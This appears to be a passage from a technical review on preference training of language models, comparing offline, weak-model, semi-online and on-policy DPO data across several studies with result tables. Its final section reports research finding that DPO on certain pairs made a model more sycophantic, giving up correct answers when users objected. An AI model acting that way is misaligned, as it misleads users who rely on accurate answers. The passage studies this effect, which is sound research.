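The reference policy is still a factor in the result, and the data affect it only through a ratio. The next table applies the formula to the one-in-a-thousand example. "Useful pairs" are those that compare an excellent response with an ordinary one.

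| Excellent among preferred | Excellent among rejected | Useful pairs per 1,000 | Excellent after DPO, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 500 | 1.9% | 27% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 10 | 2.0% | 29% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 45% | 500 | 0.12% | 0.15% | 0.7% |

In the last row, half of the preferred responses are excellent, but training hardly changes the policy because the rejected responses are nearly as good. In the second row, both sources rarely produce excellent responses, yet the target is about the same as in the first row. However, only one pair in a hundred is useful, so a developer needs far more pairs.

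Pan and colleagues infer from the formula that a model can't be expected to write much better responses than the preferred ones it learned from. This is true at β = 1 if the rejected responses come from the reference policy, because the target is then exactly $\pi_w$. At β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so the target can lie far beyond the preferred responses.

They also state a theorem that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the response never appears in the data. This is too strong for a neural network, because shared features can make unseen responses more likely, as in Song and colleagues' three-response example. The theorem is a fair warning about responses that share no features with any response in the preference pairs.

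The formula assumes unlimited data and a policy that can fit any distribution. In practice, training also has to reach the target, which is harder when both responses in a pair are very unlikely under the model. The loss can then fall while both responses stay rare, and the squeezing effect can reinforce the model's usual answers. Supervised training on the outside responses avoids both problems, but it pulls the model towards the other writer's wording as well as better answers.

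### Learning from weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested the case in the table's second row, where both sources are weak. In one experiment, the "reward" was the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 per response before training.

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
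| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

Every training response had fewer headings than the model's usual output, so supervised training reduced the number of headings the model produced. DPO instead learned from the difference between the responses in each pair, and the model added headings until nearly every word was one. Such a response must have been extremely rare under the starting model, so training on offline pairs of poor examples can move a model far into a low-density region, but the pairs contain no information about where to stop.

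The larger experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had completed supervised fine-tuning. One small model generated all the preferred responses, and a still smaller one from the same family generated the rejected ones. Nobody judged individual pairs. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Tülu after DPO |
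|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several much stronger models | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs matched the original dataset, for which GPT-4o had picked the preferred responses from a pool that included 70-billion-parameter models. Generating the weak data took about 6% as much computation and saved roughly $10,000 in GPT-4o labelling.

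Geng and colleagues explain the result with a simple classifier whose parameters form a vector. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the similarities of the better and worse teachers' vectors to the ideal vector. Learning to prefer the better teacher's labels moves the student along the difference between the teachers' vectors. The part of this movement towards the ideal is proportional to $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest is error, but in a high-dimensional space it is usually only weakly related to the student's own errors, so the student improves if training stops in time. Language models trained on similar text may well share errors, which would weaken the argument.

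Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Performance rose with the difference in quality between the two models' responses until that difference reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. But pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one left Tülu worse than before training, and the likelihoods of both responses fell. They suspect that when both responses are much better than the model's own, DPO makes good behaviour less likely. The small difference in quality would explain a lack of improvement but not the harm. The preferred responses can't be the whole cause either, since responses from the same 72-billion-parameter model helped when paired with those of still smaller models.

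These experiments show that a dataset can be useful even if it contains neither excellent responses nor the model's own. They don't show how rare the best responses were, or how on-policy training would have performed from the same starting point.

### Quality or contrast?

Pan and colleagues, who started from the same Tülu model, reached a different conclusion. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained on different pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When the rejected response was always the worst, replacing a low-quality preferred response with the best one raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred response was always the best, replacing a high-quality rejected response with the worst one raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

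In the first comparison, the quality of the preferred responses and their contrast with the rejected ones increased together. In further tests, better preferred responses added 7 to 9 points when contrast was roughly constant, while greater contrast added only about 1 point when the preferred responses were identical. On this benchmark, the quality of the preferred responses therefore mattered more than contrast.

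However, Geng and colleagues reached 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with preferred responses from a 3-billion-parameter model. They had several times as many prompts, and the evaluations may differ in detail, but such a score evidently does not require excellent preferred responses. In their data, once the preferred responses were about as good as the model's own, improving them further helped little.

Pan and colleagues also fixed the best responses as preferred and sampled the rejected ones from the current policy during training. For small β, this is nearly the same as supervised training on the preferred responses. The average gradient of $\ln\pi(y)$ over a policy's own samples is zero, because its probabilities always sum to one. Small β gives all pairs nearly equal weight, so the push away from the policy's own responses cancels on average, leaving the pull towards the preferred ones and a weak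 KL penalty. The win rates were 37.6% for this method and 35.8% for supervised training. Fresh samples contribute little if they are used only as rejected responses and the good ones among them are never selected.

In another test, replacing 10% of the data with on-policy responses raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% where the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% where they were poor. Replacing 20% was no better than replacing 10%.

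### When outside pairs beat the model's own

The clearest evidence against always using on-policy data comes from Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They ran two rounds of DPO on several models. Each round used pairs of responses either from UltraFeedback, which other models had written, or from the model at the start of that round. The preference model PairRM labelled both kinds. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0.

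| Model | Untuned | Outside pairs twice | Outside, then own | Own, then outside | Own pairs twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Llama did best when trained on its own responses throughout. Zephyr needed outside pairs first, and its own responses then added 12.5 points. The smaller models gained more from outside pairs, although differences of a point at such low win rates may be noise.

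Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied data to learn what people prefer, and later needs good responses close to its own. To test whether good responses help even when another model wrote them, they trained Zephyr on Llama's responses, which were better but less varied than UltraFeedback's. In the first round, Zephyr gained 5.4 points from Llama's responses and 12.7 from UltraFeedback. In a second round after training on UltraFeedback, it gained 8.6 points from Llama's responses, compared with 3.0 from more UltraFeedback data and 12.5 from its own responses. Another model's good responses therefore gave much of the benefit of on-policy data in the second round.

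These results seem to contradict Tajwar and colleagues, since the models furthest from good responses gained least from training on their own samples. But each on-policy round here used only one batch, and a single batch from a weak model may contain nothing worth selecting. The experiment doesn't test what many small rounds with a graded reward would achieve. It does suggest that when good responses are rare, training first on pairs from outside the model can make them likely enough to sample.

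### Refreshing the samples now and then

Iterative DPO draws new responses only between rounds of training, while semi-online DPO refreshes the sampling model more often, every $s$ training steps. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* compares several values of $s$ for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained either on mathematics or on open-ended requests. A program checked the mathematical answers, and a reward model scored the open-ended responses. GPT-4o judged the responses for the two open-ended benchmarks in the table.

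| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, refreshing the model every 100 steps ($s=100$) worked as well as refreshing it at every step ($s=1$). On open-ended requests, $s=5$ came close to fully online training. The model trained with $s=10$ scored lower on Arena-Hard, but the gap nearly disappeared with a different GPT-4 judge (61.1 against 62.8 for $s=1$). Training on open-ended requests was unstable at $s=100$. Those runs had only 1,000 prompts, so 100 steps amounted to three passes over them, whereas in mathematics 100 steps covered a small fraction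 of more than 250,000 problems.

The comparison with offline DPO in mathematics isn't quite fair, because the semi-online and online runs also updated the reference model in the KL penalty, which weakens the penalty, while the offline run kept it fixed. But the gap was even larger in the open-ended runs, where every DPO method used a fixed reference, so updating the reference can't be the main explanation.

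Tajwar and colleagues found that a lag of a few updates could slow PPO. The newer results are final scores after long DPO training, so the two findings are compatible. Neither paper varied how rare the best responses were on these realistic tasks.

### Where the computation goes

Semi-online training saves less sampling than its name suggests. Suppose training runs for 1,500 steps, each with 32 prompts drawn from a pool of 1,000, and every method samples eight responses to a prompt at a time. DPO trains on the best and worst of the eight, and GRPO trains on all of them.

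| Method | Responses generated and scored | Refreshes of the sampling model | Responses processed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, one fixed set | 8,000 | 0 | 96,000 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 384,000 | 150 | 96,000 |
| Online DPO | 384,000 | 1,500 | 96,000 |
| GRPO | 384,000 | 1,500 | 384,000 |

A larger $s$ leaves the number of samples unchanged but lets the sampling machines work through ten steps' worth of prompts in parallel instead of stopping for new weights after every step. The number of samples falls only when responses are reused, as in offline and iterative DPO. All four runs take the same number of gradient steps, but DPO's steps take less compute because it trains on only two responses per prompt.

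The computation needed for sampling depends mostly on response length. The 8-billion-parameter experiments above used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation, with responses of at most 2,048 tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes the opposite balance for models that write long reasoning before they answer, with responses averaging over 10,000 tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, generation took 20 machines and training 8, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting. The report estimates that generation used about 5 times as much computation as training for this model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model.

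Developers therefore accept some staleness even in what they call on-policy training. The Olmo system loads new weights into the sampling model while it is still generating a response, so different parts of that response can come from different versions of the policy. This raised throughput up to fourfold without hurting accuracy.

Scoring takes almost no work when a program compares two numbers, and a great deal when people read every response. A reward model falls in between because it processes each response once but doesn't generate text.

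### Checks before training

A few inexpensive measurements can indicate which kind of data a model needs.

A developer can compute the average per-token log-probability of the preferred responses under the reference policy and compare it with that of the policy's own samples. A large difference is a sign that contrastive training may lower the probability of both the preferred and rejected responses. But any particular long response is improbable, so a low log-probability doesn't mean that good responses are rare in total. The average can also hide one decisive token. If 199 tokens have a log-probability of −0.5 each and one has −10, the average is still only −0.55, although the model would choose that token about once in 22,000 attempts.

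The best reward among $N$ samples, plotted against $N$, is a more direct test of what the reference policy can produce. With $n$ scored samples for a prompt, sorted from the lowest score $r_{(1)}$ to the highest $r_{(n)}$, the average best of $N$ is

$$\sum_{i=N}^{n} r_{(i)}\,\binom{i-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{n}{N}.$$

If this curve keeps rising and the scores are right, more sampling can find better responses. A faulty reward model can also produce a rising curve, so someone should read the highest-scoring responses. A flattening curve does not settle whether on-policy training would find better responses. In the ten-token example, going from 100 draws to 300 barely improves the best response, but three on-policy rounds were enough to reach the all-good response.

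The share of prompts without a single good sample indicates how often on-policy training would start with nothing to reinforce. This share depends heavily on the number of samples per prompt. After eight failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on a prompt's success rate is still 31%, and after a thousand it is 0.3%. No practical number of samples can distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero. A single threshold for "good" also hides partial progress, which can be enough to guide training.

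Prompts with no bad sample are just as uninformative for training. In the mathematics runs of *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, about half of the problems produced only right or only wrong answers, and training skipped them. The Olmo developers sampled eight responses per prompt beforehand and removed prompts that the model solved in more than five of the eight (62.5%). With so few samples, this filter removes by chance about 14% of the prompts that the model solves half the time.

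Sun and colleagues propose a test for choosing between outside pairs and pairs of the model's own responses. For each prompt, a preference model compares two responses from the model with two from the outside dataset. Sun and colleagues recommend outside pairs if the outside responses win more than half of the comparisons. The model's share of wins was 0.62 for Llama, 0.40 for Zephyr and 0.23 for Phi-2, which agrees with the first-round results. (The paper's printed formula gives the opposite share, but its algorithm and results fit only this reading.) The test failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its share of wins was then 0.58, which favoured another such round, but outside pairs added 8.5 points and its own pairs added 5.5. An average win rate doesn't measure how varied the responses are, or whether the two in a pair differ in a useful way.

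### What recent open models combine

*Olmo 3* uses supervised fine-tuning, then offline DPO on responses from another model family, and then on-policy reinforcement learning. Its DPO stage for reasoning models applies Geng and colleagues' method to 200,000 prompts, with preferred responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B.

The developers chose this method partly because imitation had stopped improving performance. Further supervised training on the Qwen3-32B responses lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter development model from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. They also couldn't use the usual alternative, in which a judge picks from the responses of many models, because few open models have visible reasoning.

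They kept the on-policy stage as well, since the combination did best. These are averages for the 7-billion-parameter model from a single evaluation run:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

The DPO model also solved more competition problems than the supervised one when allowed up to 32 attempts per problem. The developers see this as a reason to run DPO before reinforcement learning, which can turn occasional successes into reliable ones. If they are right, offline pairs helped with the hardest step in on-policy training, which is producing the first successes. But 32 attempts are too few to show much about solutions rarer than about one in a hundred.

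On-policy training of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, raised its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 23.3 to 57.9 but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 69.7% to 59.8%.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing the Olmo pairs for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. The model's developers give the same reason, that pairs remain informative when imitating the preferred responses no longer helps. At first, DPO made the model less accurate, apparently because the mechanism that spreads tokens evenly over the experts had settings suited to the higher learning rates of earlier stages. DPO worked once they switched that mechanism off. A failed offline run can therefore have a cause unrelated to coverage or rare responses.

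Training on pairs from two different models can also change behaviour that the developer didn't intend to change. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% in the DPO stage. Training only on the pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B gave 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses gave 0.6%. Hardly any of the data involved a user objecting to an answer, and the researchers found no examples of a model giving up a correct answer in response.

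A possible reason, based on Pan and colleagues' formula, is that DPO amplifies whatever one writer does more often than the other, whether or not it makes a response better. Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in. Preference pairs built from many models' responses, as judged by GPT-4.1, had less than half the effect, probably because no single writer's habits dominated. The reinforcement learning that followed left the rate roughly unchanged.
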